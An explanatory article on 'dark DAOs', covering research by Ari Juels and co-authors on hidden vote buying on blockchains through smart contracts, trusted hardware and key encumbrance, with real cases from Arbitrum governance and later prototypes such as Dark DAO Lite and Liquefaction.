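# Dark DAOs: Ari Juels and co-authors on hidden vote buying on blockchains

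## Why are votes on a blockchain easy to buy?

A dark DAO is a decentralized cartel that secretly buys votes on a blockchain. Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels introduced the idea in July 2018 in *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, a post on the research blog Hacking Distributed. They claimed that wherever voters on a blockchain make their own keys, anyone can buy votes cheaply and reliably, whatever identity checks the election has. They also claimed that a buyer with the right kind of computer chip can hide how many people have sold their votes from everyone else, perhaps even the organizer.

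A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, so that no single operator can rewrite it. Ethereum, the most relevant blockchain here, records payments in a currency called ether and also stores programs called smart contracts. A smart contract can hold funds and pay them out under fixed rules, and it runs as written, without an operator. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that keeps its rules and treasury in smart contracts and whose members decide by vote. Members usually get one vote for each token they hold, and tokens trade on exchanges much as shares do.

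To vote, a holder signs a message with a private key, the secret number that controls a blockchain address. Anyone can generate a key on a home computer and use the new address without an authority's approval. Blockchains that work this way are called permissionless, and most of the 2018 argument depends on this property.

Secret vote buying also requires trusted hardware, a protected area of a processor, such as Intel's SGX, whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Through a process called remote attestation, the chip can prove to someone over a network that it is running a particular program. Media companies use this to make sure that a customer's machine will not copy a rented film. A briber, the party paying for a vote, could use it to make sure that a voter votes as agreed.

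Anyone with enough money can already buy tokens and vote with them, but vote buying separates the vote from the financial stake. Someone who buys tokens to push through a harmful decision loses money when their price falls. Renting the votes for a week costs a fraction of the token price and avoids that loss.

### Three obstacles

In political elections, votes are sometimes bought for a glass of beer, but vote buying seldom works well as a market. Daian and colleagues give three reasons, drawn from earlier scholarship. Vote buying is usually a crime, including under US federal law. The secret ballot lets a voter take a bribe and still vote as she likes. And a voter who sells her vote has no guarantee that the briber will pay.

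All three protections are weaker on a blockchain, though not equally. The law probably weakens least, since the authors say only that pseudonyms and tangled jurisdictions give bribers some cover. Secrecy is mostly lost. In the polls the authors examined, each vote was recorded on a public ledger beside the address that cast it, so a briber or a program could look it up. Payment is no longer a worry either, because the briber can place the money in a smart contract that releases it once the vote appears. The briber and the vote seller then don't need to trust each other, only the blockchain, which they already trust with their money.

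Low turnout keeps the price of votes down. Small holders who think their tokens will not change the result lose little by selling their votes, and holders who never meant to vote lose even less.

### Receipt-freeness and coercion resistance

Cryptographers were working on bribery in electronic elections long before blockchains existed. David Chaum's mix networks, an early building block, let people send messages anonymously and still get a receipt showing that the message had been submitted. Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra later pointed out that electronic voting schemes of their day gave each voter cryptographic proof of how she had voted, which a briber would want to see before paying. They therefore defined receipt-freeness, the property that a voter cannot obtain such proof even if she wants it.

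Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson then showed that receipt-freeness is not enough, because someone using bribes or threats can ask for more than a receipt, such as the voter's key. They defined a stronger property, coercion resistance, which requires that nobody can verify that a bribed or threatened voter obeyed. In some coercion-resistant schemes, a voter can go along with the briber and later use her key to change her vote, and nobody can trace a vote to a person.

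All of this assumes that the voter has a secret which the briber lacks. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson state that either a trusted third party generates the keys or the participants generate them together through a special protocol. A government running an election can act as the third party. On a permissionless blockchain nobody can, because participants come and go without knowing each other and each makes a key alone. Nobody can tell from an address how its key was created or who else controls it. The key may have been held from the start inside a program that follows the briber's instructions (later work calls this key encumbrance), in which case the voter has no secret of her own that would let her disobey the briber.

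Identity checks do not prevent vote buying. A register that admits each person only once stops a rich holder from posing as a thousand voters, but a thousand real people can still sell their votes. Daian and colleagues named two identity systems of the time, uPort and Circles, as exposed because both relied on keys that users made themselves. They concluded more broadly that all on-chain voting with self-made keys degenerates into rule by the rich. They supported this claim with worked examples and intuition, and acknowledged that it still needed proof.

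### The CarbonVote contract

The authors fully implemented one attack, on an informal poll of ether holders called CarbonVote. It is best known for a 2016 vote on how to respond to a theft from The DAO, an early DAO. Holders voted by sending a transaction from their account to one of two addresses, one for yes and one for no. When the poll closed, CarbonVote's website added up the ether in the accounts behind each answer. Holders could change their vote by voting again, and only the last vote counted.

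That last rule makes bribery harder. If votes were final, a contract could pay as soon as someone voted yes. Under CarbonVote's rules, a seller could take the money and then switch to no, or move the ether elsewhere before the count. The contract described by Juels and his co-authors prevents both by holding the ether itself until the poll ends.

Suppose that a poll stands at 450 ether for yes and 520 for no, and that a briber wants yes to win.

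1. The briber pays 2 ether into a fund inside the contract, which the authors named BRIBEPOOL.
2. Three holders who had not planned to vote lock 60, 30 and 10 ether in the contract. For each ether they receive one VOTECOIN, a token that works as a claim ticket.
3. At the end of the poll the contract votes yes with all 100 ether, and yes wins by 550 to 520.
4. Each VOTECOIN now entitles its owner to one ether. If the contract splits the bribe evenly, each also earns 0.02 ether, and the three sellers leave with 61.2, 30.6 and 10.2 ether.

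The briber has overturned a deficit of 70 by paying 2 ether. The contract could also pay the sellers in instalments, or in advance, since their votes are certain once the ether is locked. Several bribers who have never met can pay into the same pool.

Sellers risk their ether losing value while it is locked. They can avoid this by passing their VOTECOIN tokens on to someone who is happy to hold ether for a few weeks and has no interest in the poll. The ether behind the tokens stays committed to yes. The authors reason that anyone indifferent to the result should lock their ether whenever the contract guarantees that they will not lose by it, though that guarantee depends on the contract's code being sound.

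The scheme's weakness is that it is public. Anyone can read the contract, see how much ether it holds and work out how many votes the briber has bought. Opponents can bring out more voters or offer a bribe of their own. The people running the poll could leave the contract's address out of the count, and the operators who add new entries to the ledger could refuse its transactions if they thought the bribe endangered Ethereum. Juels and his co-authors turned to trusted hardware to avoid this exposure.

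### Open vote markets

Some businesses have since begun buying votes openly. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, by Colebrander and Nave, surveys the main platforms with data up to March 2025. On LobbyFi, the most straightforward of them, token holders delegate their votes but keep their tokens, and can withdraw at any time. LobbyFi pools the votes and sells them as a bloc, one proposal at a time. A customer can buy the bloc at a fixed price in ether or bid for it in an auction. The side with the higher total wins the auction if the bids reach a minimum; otherwise the bloc abstains. LobbyFi's team chooses which proposals to list and sets the prices, charging about 1% of the expected gain when a proposal has an identifiable beneficiary. If the team considers a proposal harmful, it sells no votes on it and votes against it.

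LobbyFi was especially active in the DAO of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum whose token is ARB. By early 2025 it controlled a bloc of about 19 million ARB votes, equal to between 8 and 15% of the votes cast on a typical proposal. A single wallet supplied over 92% of these votes. The fixed price for the bloc ranged from 0.45 to 18.85 ether, always less than 1% of what the tokens were worth. Colebrander and Nave counted only 5.2 ether of fixed-price sales in the first quarter of 2025, against a possible 81 if someone had bought the bloc on every proposal.

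Other platforms are less clear cases of vote buying. Event Horizon offered token holders a yield of about 15% for their votes, but the holders of some 200 membership tokens decided by majority how to cast those votes, so nobody was paying for a particular result. Event Horizon later switched to AI agents that act for users based on what they say they generally want. In response, Curia, an Arbitrum delegate (someone who votes on behalf of other token holders), voted to withdraw the 7 million ARB that the DAO had lent to the project, arguing that the DAO had never approved the change. Hidden Hand had handled far more money, over $35 million in payments that the trade openly calls bribes, but the votes it paid for only decide where newly issued tokens go, not how a DAO is run.

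The best-documented purchase took place in the election of an Arbitrum oversight committee, which closed on 3 April 2025. According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, a user named hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ether, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in support of Joseph Schiarizzi. That is roughly 50 cents per thousand votes. Schiarizzi said he had not asked for them. The pay for the seat was about 66 ether over a year, including bonuses.

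The purchase failed to win Schiarizzi one of the three seats. He came fourth with 26.3 million votes, 14.4 million behind the candidate in third place, according to the tally on Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo* election page. Without the bought votes, he would have had about 7 million and come sixth. One group of delegates later observed that the same purchase could have decided a race for five seats.

A second case came in late 2025, when blockful, a firm that studies the security of DAO voting, bought LobbyFi's votes in the election for Arbitrum's Security Council. The council's twelve members can make emergency upgrades and veto proposals. Blockful announced the purchase within minutes in its *Governance Security* post, called it a stress test and said it would resign the seat if elected. A commenter put the price at 1.4 ether. Delegates who still had votes in reserve then pushed blockful out of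 the six winning places. They could do so because blockful had disclosed the purchase while voting was still open, which another buyer might not have done.

Token voting in general has since declined. Obol's *Update on Governance and Staking* notes that the crypto projects Jupiter and Scroll suspended their voting arrangements. Scroll was one of the networks on which LobbyFi operated. The Defiant's *DAO governance platform Tally shuts down after six years* reported that Tally, which supplied voting software to hundreds of organizations, had announced it was closing for lack of demand. The decline may not last. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, found that investors were debating DAOs again in June.

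Arbitrum's delegates considered whether to ban vote buying after the April 2025 election, and many of those who spoke up opposed a ban. Some argued that holders have the right to delegate their tokens to whomever they like, whether or not they are paid. One contributor to the forum thread *DAO Discussion* argued that people will always rent out any power that comes with a tradable token, and that they had been doing so for years on the exchanges Curve and Balancer. In the same thread, the Lampros DAO team pointed out that the community knew who had bought the votes, and for whom, only because the sale was public. Several delegates feared that a ban would drive the trade into private deals that nobody could monitor.

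Bribes arguably did some good in one case. In 2022, after an $80 million hack, a project called Tribe DAO voted to compensate the victims and then reversed itself. Two of the victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, publicly offered token holders about 10 cents per token, over $9 million in all, to vote for repayment. That September, Tribe DAO agreed to repay everyone. As Colebrander and Nave acknowledge, Olympus and Frax had lost about $21 million between them, so they had a financial interest in the outcome.

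Even delegates who opposed a ban worried about legitimacy. One wrote that if a candidate won by fewer votes than LobbyFi controls, the DAO would always wonder whether it had got the best person. The organizers of a later Arbitrum election tried to address this worry without a ban. Under the rules in *2026 AGV Council Elections*, a candidate who would have lost without votes from a vote-buying platform must face a second vote of all token holders to keep the seat, but the DAO can apply this rule only to purchases it can detect.

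## How would a dark DAO buy votes in secret?

The CarbonVote contract ran on a public ledger, so anyone could watch it. The hidden version moves the bargaining off the blockchain and into trusted hardware on both the briber's and the seller's side. In 2018 the authors had not built this version, but the Hacking Distributed post outlines and diagrams how its parts would fit together.

### The wallet and the network

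The seller keeps her private key in a wallet program that the briber supplies and that runs in trusted hardware on her own machine. Before promising her anything, the briber uses remote attestation to confirm that she is running this program and to see how many tokens it controls. She can spend and receive money with the wallet as usual, and can even move her tokens out, though she then loses the bribe. She cannot cast a vote that contradicts the briber's instructions. The program votes as agreed and sends a receipt.

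The seller needs a guarantee as well. On the briber's side, a network of computers with trusted hardware keeps a shared list of sellers and their tokens. Through attestation, the seller can check that the network's program will pay everyone who keeps the bargain and that her own wallet will never hand her money to the briber. Both sides have to trust the maker of the chip. After the vote, the network can publish a short cryptographic summary of the people it owes, and each seller can prove she is among them. The outline leaves open how she would collect the money unnoticed, since a claim on a public ledger is visible too.

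The network adds up the pledges privately and does nothing until they reach a threshold, such as 10% of all tokens. If pledges stop at 9%, the vote goes ahead as if nobody had tried to buy it, and the organizers can try again later. If pledges reach 10%, the wallets vote, and their votes look like any others on the ledger.

Outsiders therefore cannot learn how many people have sold their votes, how much money is behind the scheme or how close it is to acting. The organizers can also hide the totals from themselves, since the network can compute them without showing them to anyone. Juels and his co-authors add that even the creator might not know the precise logic of the attack. This is harder to picture, because someone has to write the program and sellers have to check it. They most likely mean that the program is known but its settings, such as the threshold, are secret.

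### Why small holders would sell

Votes are cheap partly because so few holders use them. Finance Magnates' *Vitalik Buterin*, an article on the Ethereum co-founder's views, puts turnout in the CarbonVote poll on The DAO at 4.5%.

Even holders who care about the result have a reason to sell their votes. *Votes as buy orders*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, explains that a seller receives the whole bribe but bears only a small part of the harm. Suppose that a bad decision would cost a DAO's members $10 million, and that one member holds a ten-thousandth of the tokens, so her share of the loss would be $1,000. If her vote has one chance in 100,000 of deciding the result, selling it costs her a penny on average, and she profits from a bribe of one dollar. If thousands of members make the same calculation, together they can lose the $10 million.

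Low turnout also reduces the number of votes a briber needs. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which Juels co-authored, gives the example of a DAO in which half of the votes go unused and ordinary voters favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders (whales) can defeat it with 12.6% of all tokens. A briber who rented that many votes from the whales would have the same power.

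### The pivotal bribe

A briber can do better still by promising to pay extra for a vote that turns out to be decisive. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó worked out this scheme long before dark DAOs. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) opens with the example of a property developer who wants three neighbours to sell their shared green space at a terrible price. The developer promises each of them a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote decides the result. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only three pence in bribes.

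The same reasoning works in a larger election. Suppose 1,001 people have one vote each, and each would lose $100 if a proposal passed. A briber offers everyone $1 for a yes vote, plus another $100 if the proposal passes by exactly one vote, in which case every yes vote is decisive. The table shows what one voter ends up with.

| How the other 1,000 vote | She votes no | She votes yes |
|---|---|---|
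| Fewer than 500 yes: the proposal fails whatever she does | $0 | $1 |
| Exactly 500 yes: she decides | $0 | $1 (a $100 loss, repaid, plus $1) |
| More than 500 yes: the proposal passes whatever she does | −$100 | −$99 |

Voting yes leaves her a dollar better off in every row. If all 1,001 voters see this, the proposal passes unanimously and the briber never has to make the $100 payments. The briber spends $1,001 to impose losses of $100,100. Offering one cent instead of a dollar would reduce the briber's spending to $10.01. A plain bribe, paid for a yes vote regardless of the count, would cost about $50,100 because the briber would have to compensate a bare majority in full.

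*DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, including Juels, 2023) applies the scheme to dark DAOs. Here a voter gains U if the result is yes and loses U if it is no, and the briber wants the result to be no. The briber pays a small sum ε for every no vote and adds a larger sum P if the vote is decisive. With n voters the total cost is n × ε, which can be as small as the briber likes. The paper does not define P, but the argument works only if P is at least 2U, the difference between gaining U and losing it.

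The price stays low only if voters believe the briber would pay. If exactly 501 people in the example voted yes, all 501 votes would be decisive and the briber would owe $50,601. The briber expects to keep that money but must convince voters that it is available. Dal Bó's developer could rely on a reputation for keeping promises, while a dark DAO would rely on attested code and, presumably, on funds locked in a smart contract. The scheme is therefore cheap to run but still needs a good deal of capital.

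Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, had already described a related bribe, which he credited to Andrew Miller. In the system under attack, people vote on a fact and earn a reward for siding with the majority. The attacker promises to pay anyone who votes for a false answer slightly more than that reward, but only if that answer loses. Everyone then has a reason to vote for the false answer, so it wins and the attacker pays nothing. Buterin noted that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness and has survived anyway. He suggested that there may be enough altruistic participants to make attackers unsure of success.

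Altruism also matters for the pivotal bribe, because Dal Bó's basic result assumes that voters care about the outcome and the money but not about how they themselves vote. A voter who would feel $5 worth of shame at voting yes needs a bribe of more than $5, whether or not the vote is decisive. If all 1,001 voters felt that way, buying every vote would cost over $5,000. Dal Bó also found that the nearly free version fails under a unanimity rule, where every vote is decisive, and when voters can make binding contracts with each other. It also fails if votes are secret and the briber can observe only the final decision. In the published version, Dal Bó (2007) says a key condition is that the briber can reward decisive votes differently. Public ledgers make this possible, since anyone can see the margin and who voted which way.

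A competing briber can also push up the price, although in Dal Bó's model even a small cost of entry may keep competitors away. Secrecy could help the first briber because competitors cannot outbid an offer they don't know about.

Austgen and colleagues argue that a DAO with many small holders is cheaper to bribe than one with a few whales. A whale's vote is more likely to be decisive, so a whale charges more for the same number of tokens. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) makes a similar case about bribing the miners who maintain Bitcoin's ledger. But with many small holders, the briber has to reach far more people. Austgen and colleagues see this as the main practical obstacle to pivotal bribes, and argue that a dark DAO would remove it. Elsewhere in their own paper, they write that the cost of bribery rises with decentralization. That is consistent with their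 claim about small holders only if "cost" there refers to the effort of organizing the sellers.

### Uses beyond one election

A dark DAO can also make money without anyone paying bribes. Juels and his co-authors called their example the Fishy DAO, after a computer game in which a small fish grows by eating smaller ones. Members pledge coins towards an attack on a cryptocurrency. When the pledges reach a hidden threshold, members receive a signal to short the currency, which means borrowing coins and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply after the attack. The profits pay for the next attack. If too few people join, the Fishy DAO refunds its members, perhaps after destroying some of their money to give them a reason to recruit.

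This plan needs secrecy even more than vote buying does. If traders could watch the pledges grow, the price would fall before the members had placed their bets. Members must also be unable to sell the signal to outsiders. The design therefore lets each member check that a signal is real but also forge convincing fakes, so an outsider offered a leaked signal can't tell whether it is genuine.

A dark DAO can also do damage if people learn about it. Bob, expecting to lose an election to Alice, could buy votes for Alice and let the news get out, so that her victory looks corrupt. Austgen and colleagues point out that knowledge of a dark DAO's existence alone might discredit a result, since nobody could show that the DAO was small. Its operators could also choose to prove a single fact, such as that its members held at least 10% of all tokens.

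The same technique works on identities. If a blockchain system paid every registered person a weekly basic income, a buyer could offer a poor person cash today for a year of payments, and trusted hardware could ensure the payments reached the buyer. Someone with good credit could rent out their identity for credit checks. The authors considered letting people reclaim a sold identity by appearing in person at an office. They expected buyers to respond by demanding collateral, or by working with businesses like bail bondsmen that collect through contracts and intimidation.

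Quadratic voting is vulnerable for a related reason. It limits the power of whales by making a holder's voting weight the square root of her tokens. In an example from Austgen and colleagues, a whale with 256 tokens has a weight of 16. She keeps 4 tokens and lends 4 to each of 63 people whose keys a dark DAO controls, and the dark DAO makes sure she gets them back. The 64 accounts then have a weight of 2 each, or 128 in all, which is eight times her original weight. Identity checks would not prevent this either.

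Blockchains themselves depend on a kind of vote. The computers that maintain a ledger must agree on which entries are valid, and their weight in that decision depends on their computing power or, in "proof of stake" systems, on the coins they have locked up. The 2018 authors saw little reason to think that proof of stake would resist bribery. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) tested this for Ethereum, which now uses proof of stake, with three bribery contracts that the researchers built: one buys votes for a competing version of the ledger, one pays participants to leave, and one sells influence over the random numbers Ethereum relies on. Because these were ordinary smart contracts, the work supports the claim that such votes can be bought, but not that they can be bought in secret.

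### How well the 2018 conclusions have held up

The first broad conclusion that Juels and his co-authors drew from these designs was that on-chain voting degrades into plutocracy, or rule by the rich. Later accounts of DAOs agree. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024), in *Perils of current DAO governance*, reviewed existing voting systems and found that wealthy holders dominate and that vote buying is easy. Han (2025), in *A Review of DAO Governance*, identified as a distinct problem that whales, or large token holders, have different interests from ordinary users. Fortune (2026) reported that a few whales often settle the disputes that the betting site Polymarket refers to token holders.

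None of this shows that vote buying is to blame. Wealth brings power without bribery when each token carries a vote. One participant in *On the impossibility of on-chain plutocracy governance*, a discussion among users of the Polkadot blockchain, blamed the project's initial token distribution, which let some individuals build up outsized holdings. The bolder part of the 2018 claim is that even one vote per person would decay into plutocracy if people made their own keys. These accounts of token voting do not test that part.

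The authors also concluded that permissionless voting requires trusted hardware. If a voter's key may be locked inside a briber's program, an honest election needs some assurance that she has seen the key herself, and they argued that only more trusted hardware could provide it. The need for assurance follows from their design, but the claim that only hardware can provide it is less secure, because they did not prove that every other approach must fail. *Votes as buy orders* instead proposes a voting system that makes voters bear more of the consequences of their choice, so that selling is less attractive even if the briber stays hidden.

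Representatives of Decred, Polkadot and Tezos, three projects that let coin holders vote on their rules, made a similar suggestion in July 2018. Defending on-chain voting, they told CoinDesk for *The 'Dark DAO' Threat* that the key was to make attacks more expensive. Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos, said that voters need enough "skin in the game". That is a good answer to a briber who must win over large holders, but a weaker one for a small holder, whose vote has almost no chance of saving her stake. Jake Yocom-Piatt of Decred conceded that vote buying was hard to defend against, but said off-chain voting had the same problem. Juels acknowledged that many cryptocurrency users would hate to rely on trusted hardware and suggested social deterrents instead. Daian expected those to be imperfect.

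Juels and his co-authors wanted votes to serve as "signals not decisions" until someone found a remedy. This limits the damage, because people can ignore a poll that looks suspicious. But a bought poll can still mislead the people making the decision, particularly if the purchase is hidden. CarbonVote, the one poll for which the authors had built a working attack, was only a signal.

Their last safeguard was users' freedom to leave. In a hard fork, a blockchain's developers publish new rules, and each user chooses whether to install them or keep the old version. They thought this protected Bitcoin and Ethereum users better than a binding vote, which by default also applies to users who aren't paying attention, though they claimed only "some evidence" for this. But if a bought vote sends a DAO's treasury to an attacker, a member who leaves gets nothing back unless the whole blockchain reverses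 the payment.

Other early readers doubted the threat was real. Griff Green of the charity project Giveth dismissed the work as "mental masturbation". He told CoinDesk that hardly any DAOs existed yet, so there was no basis for predicting how one might subvert another. Luke Duncan of Aragon, which made software for DAOs, thought the same techniques might help legitimate groups protect their privacy. Juels responded to the general skepticism by saying that people assume theoretical problems will not materialize "until a catastrophe occurs".

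Green's point about numbers was soon out of date. By November 2023, DAOs held more than $17 billion, according to Austgen and colleagues. They still judged that dark DAOs were not a current threat, because most DAOs were not decentralized enough for a briber to need one. In those DAOs, a briber could settle a vote by contacting a few large token holders, without a secret network of small sellers.

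## Has a dark DAO been built?

Dark DAOs have been built, but only as research software. Austgen and colleagues released a working dark DAO and its code in November 2023. They thought few bribers had any use for one yet, but wanted DAO communities to understand the risk and start on countermeasures. They also built a simpler, less secret version, and the following year they rebuilt both on a general-purpose wallet.

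Austgen and colleagues also widened the definition of a dark DAO. In 2018 the term meant a cartel that bought votes, but they use it for any DAO that corrupts a system of credentials, whatever the credentials are for. One of their examples is a privacy pool, a group of cryptocurrency users who mix their transactions so that outsiders cannot tell them apart. Some pools might admit only people who can prove they are not on a sanctions list. A member could rent her place to someone on the list, and a dark DAO could enforce the deal.

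A dark DAO in this wider sense has three properties. Opacity means that nobody reading the blockchain can count the participants or tell them from other credential holders. Fair exchange means that the seller gets paid if and only if the briber gets the agreed use of the credential, so a seller cannot take the money and then cancel the credential before the briber can use it. Bounded scope means that the seller gives up only that use and agreed costs such as transaction fees.

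Fair exchange and bounded scope are hard to combine. If a voter hands over her private key, the briber can vote with it but can also take her coins. If she keeps the key, she can change her vote after the briber has paid.

### Alice sells one vote

Key encumbrance solves this problem by giving the key to a program instead of a person. Suppose Alice belongs to a DAO that votes on Snapshot, a website where DAOs hold polls without recording each vote on a blockchain. Snapshot hosted more than 28,000 voting spaces in 2023, typically one for each DAO. To vote, Alice signs a message with her private key and submits it to the site for free. She can change her vote until the poll closes, so a signed vote alone is worth little to a briber.

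The program therefore has to generate Alice's key itself. It runs in trusted hardware and never shows the key to anyone. Alice owns the wallet and gives it instructions from a separate, ordinary account. To spend coins, she has the program sign the payment.

The program applies a stricter rule to votes. For each proposal, Alice can either unlock the vote for her own use or assign it to the dark DAO. Once she assigns it, the program will not sign any message from her about that proposal and signs the briber's choice instead. She can still spend her coins and vote on other proposals, or sell those votes to a different dark DAO.

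Many DAOs on Snapshot weigh each vote by the tokens a member held when the proposal was created. In those DAOs, Alice could sell her tokens during the poll without reducing the weight of the vote she had sold. The CarbonVote contract, by contrast, had to lock up the vote sellers' ether until the count.

Alice might try to cheat by signing a contrary vote before she makes the deal and submitting it later. Snapshot's format makes this impractical because each vote refers to a digital fingerprint of the proposal, which depends on its exact wording and creation time, so Alice cannot sign a vote on a proposal that does not exist yet. Votes would be harder to buy this way in an election with predictable ballots, because the program would have to restrict Alice's key from the moment it was made, or keep a record of everything she had ever signed, which would add to her fees.

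Encumbrance can also restrict what people do with coins, which lets a dark DAO defeat quadratic voting. The whale described earlier, who spread 256 tokens over 64 accounts, gained eight times her original voting weight. In general, dividing tokens equally among n accounts multiplies their voting weight by √n, because T tokens have a weight of √T in one account and a combined weight of √(nT) in n accounts. Doubling her influence again, to 16 times her original weight, would take four times as many accounts, or 256 with one token each. If the system checks identities, nearly all of those accounts must belong to other people, who could keep the tokens she lent them. The program prevents this by blocking them from spending her tokens.

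### The prototype and its price

In the 2018 outline, each seller ran trusted hardware on her own machine. Austgen and colleagues moved the wallet to Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain whose computers run smart contracts inside trusted hardware. This lets a Sapphire contract hold a private key, which an ordinary smart contract cannot do because every computer on the network could read it. Sellers therefore need no special chip, and the researchers could write the dark DAO in Ethereum's usual programming language without expert knowledge of trusted hardware.

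At the prices of 27 October 2023, Alice would have paid $0.00328 in fees for four transactions, or about a third of a US cent. Of this, $0.00198 was for creating the account and accepting the voting rules, which she does only once. The other $0.0013 was for entering the dark DAO and collecting the bribe, which she would pay again for each vote she sold. The briber would have spent about two cents on putting the contracts on the blockchain, plus the bribes themselves. Fees this low matter for the pivotal bribe, which relies on paying a tiny sum to many people, because Alice would still keep most of a one-cent bribe.

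Juels and his co-authors considered what an investigator could learn by posing as a briber. She would discover the addresses and voting weights of the people who sold to her, but paying for their votes would encourage the trade, and the sellers could move their tokens to new addresses before the DAO blacklisted the old ones. She could also see the bribes others were offering, because sellers have to be able to find them. From those offers she could work out an upper limit on the dark DAO's activity, but not how many people had accepted.

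This analysis assumes that the hardware leaks nothing. But Sapphire publishes the sender and recipient of every transaction, and it stores data outside the protected area, where access patterns can reveal information. An observer could probably count the accounts that deal with the dark DAO's contracts. Linking them to voters would be harder, because Alice gives her instructions from a different account than the one that votes. On Sapphire, the prototype therefore comes close to the opacity in the definition but does not fully achieve it.

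### Dark DAO Lite

Setting up an encumbered account and looking for bribes is a nuisance for ordinary token holders, so Austgen and colleagues built a second version, Dark DAO Lite, in which most participants only need to buy a token.

A DAO's token normally combines the right to vote with the right to own and sell the token. The program Dark DAO Lite separates these rights. A holder deposits her tokens at a new address that the program controls and receives an equal number of substitutes, called DD tokens, which trade on Ethereum but carry no vote. The program pools the votes and auctions them to the highest bidder, one proposal at a time. Anyone can later exchange a DD token for an original one plus a share of the auction income.

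In October 2023, depositing tokens and creating DD tokens cost about $4.16, and converting them back cost about $3.63, nearly all in Ethereum fees. Juels and his co-authors expected a few specialist traders to do the conversions and sell DD tokens on exchanges, so most holders would never pay these fees.

Juels and his co-authors reason that a DD token should never be worth much less than the original, since its owner can always convert it back for a small fee. The DD token also earns a share of the bribes, so someone who never votes would do better to hold it. This argument depends on holders trusting the program to return their deposits, and a holder who feared a flaw in the hardware would want a discount. If holders did trust the program, the pool could grow large without most of them ever thinking about a particular election.

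LobbyFi's business works much the same way, except that its team screens out proposals it considers harmful. The auction in Dark DAO Lite has no such filter, and the program does not even check that the proposal exists.

That last shortcut exposes the sellers. Whoever wins an auction receives a signed vote from every account in the pool, so an investigator could bid on an invented proposal and see the addresses. Redemptions also reveal addresses. Someone who converts a DD token receives an original token from one of the program's accounts, which often holds another person's deposit. An investigator could gradually map the pool by depositing and redeeming repeatedly. The prototype makes this harder by paying out the oldest deposits first. A mandatory waiting period would also help, because the investigator would have to tie up more tokens.

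The size of the pool is public in any case, since anyone can look up how many DD tokens are in circulation. This reveals much of what trusted hardware was meant to hide in the 2018 design. Opponents of a proposal could see how many votes were for sale and prepare for a purchase, much as they could with the open CarbonVote contract. The authors suggest that a later version might create fake DD tokens to disguise the total.

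### Liquefaction

In December 2024 the group generalized the voting wallet in *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024), which challenges the assumption behind most cryptocurrency systems that each private key belongs to one person or organization. The new wallet attaches rules for several users to a single key, so that people can rent, share or pool whatever its address holds. Dark DAOs are one of its many applications, and the team rebuilt both the basic and the Lite version on it. According to Oasis' *Papers* page, the work later appeared at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

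The project website for *Liquefaction* lists other markets that the wallet could open up. For example, people could trade tokens that they are supposed to keep locked for a set period. They would sell control of the address without moving the tokens. The wallet also has honest uses. In their earlier paper, the researchers mentioned ConstitutionDAO, a group that raised money in public to bid for a copy of the US Constitution and lost the auction. A DAO with a hidden treasury would not have shown rival bidders how much it could afford.

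In one test, the team encumbered the key of an address holding a soulbound token, a digital badge that its holder cannot transfer. Flashbots, an organization that works on how Ethereum orders transactions, cooperated in the test. The badge stays at the same address, so the blockchain shows no change of holder, but the program can let someone else use it. Voting systems that rely on non-transferable badges to identify people would therefore be vulnerable too. The team also disclosed its work to Lido, Optimism and Arbitrum, three large DAOs.

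A public demonstration has since let strangers rent a valuable asset in this way. Oasis' *Liquefaction* article describes how users bid to hold a picture from the Bored Ape collection for at least 15 minutes. The winner can prove ownership and enter the members-only area but cannot move the picture to another address. The picture had changed hands 34 times when the article appeared. Oasis was promoting its own blockchain, and the demonstration involved no votes, but it showed encumbrance working outside a laboratory. According to Oasis, the program runs on a blockchain because the owner of a single protected machine could unplug it and leave with the assets. The company now promotes a product called *Privana* as a practical implementation of the research.

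### How serious is the threat?

Austgen and colleagues relied on other researchers' measurements for their view that DAOs were too concentrated for dark DAOs to be a current threat. They also proposed their own measure, voting-bloc entropy, and used it to prove how concentration affects the scale of bribery. The measure treats voters with the same interests as one bloc, however many accounts they have, and a DAO scores higher the smaller its largest bloc is. In the version they use for their proofs, the score is −log₂(s), where s is the largest bloc's share of the tokens. The score is 1 if the largest bloc has half the tokens and 2 if it has a quarter.

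The measure indicates how many votes a briber has to buy. Suppose a proposal needs the votes of just over 50 of a DAO's 100 tokens, and the briber belongs to the DAO's largest bloc. If the bloc holds 40 tokens, the briber must buy the votes of a little over 10 more, but if it holds only 10, the briber must buy the votes of over 40, probably from many small holders. An outside briber faces a similar problem. A dark DAO provides the organization needed to buy votes from thousands of strangers.

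These results concern the number of votes and sellers, not the price, so they do not settle the 2023 paper's conflicting statements about whether decentralization makes bribery cheaper or more expensive. In the 2025 version, Fábrega and colleagues advise DAOs that the scale of bribery grows with decentralization.

The 2025 paper also measured blocs in 34 DAOs, using past votes to infer which members had similar interests. The table shows results for five of these DAOs. The bloc shares are derived from the average scores. The fourth column shows the Nakamoto coefficient, usually defined as the smallest number of holders who together control a majority.

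| DAO | Average score | Largest bloc's share | Nakamoto coefficient | Average turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.99 | about 50% | 20 | 20.2% |
| Arbitrum | 0.93 | about 53% | 24 | 19.2% |
| Uniswap | 0.74 | about 60% | 28 | 9.6% |
| Decentraland | 0.60 | about 66% | 6 | 4.6% |
| Aave | 0.54 | about 69% | 9 | 0.7% |

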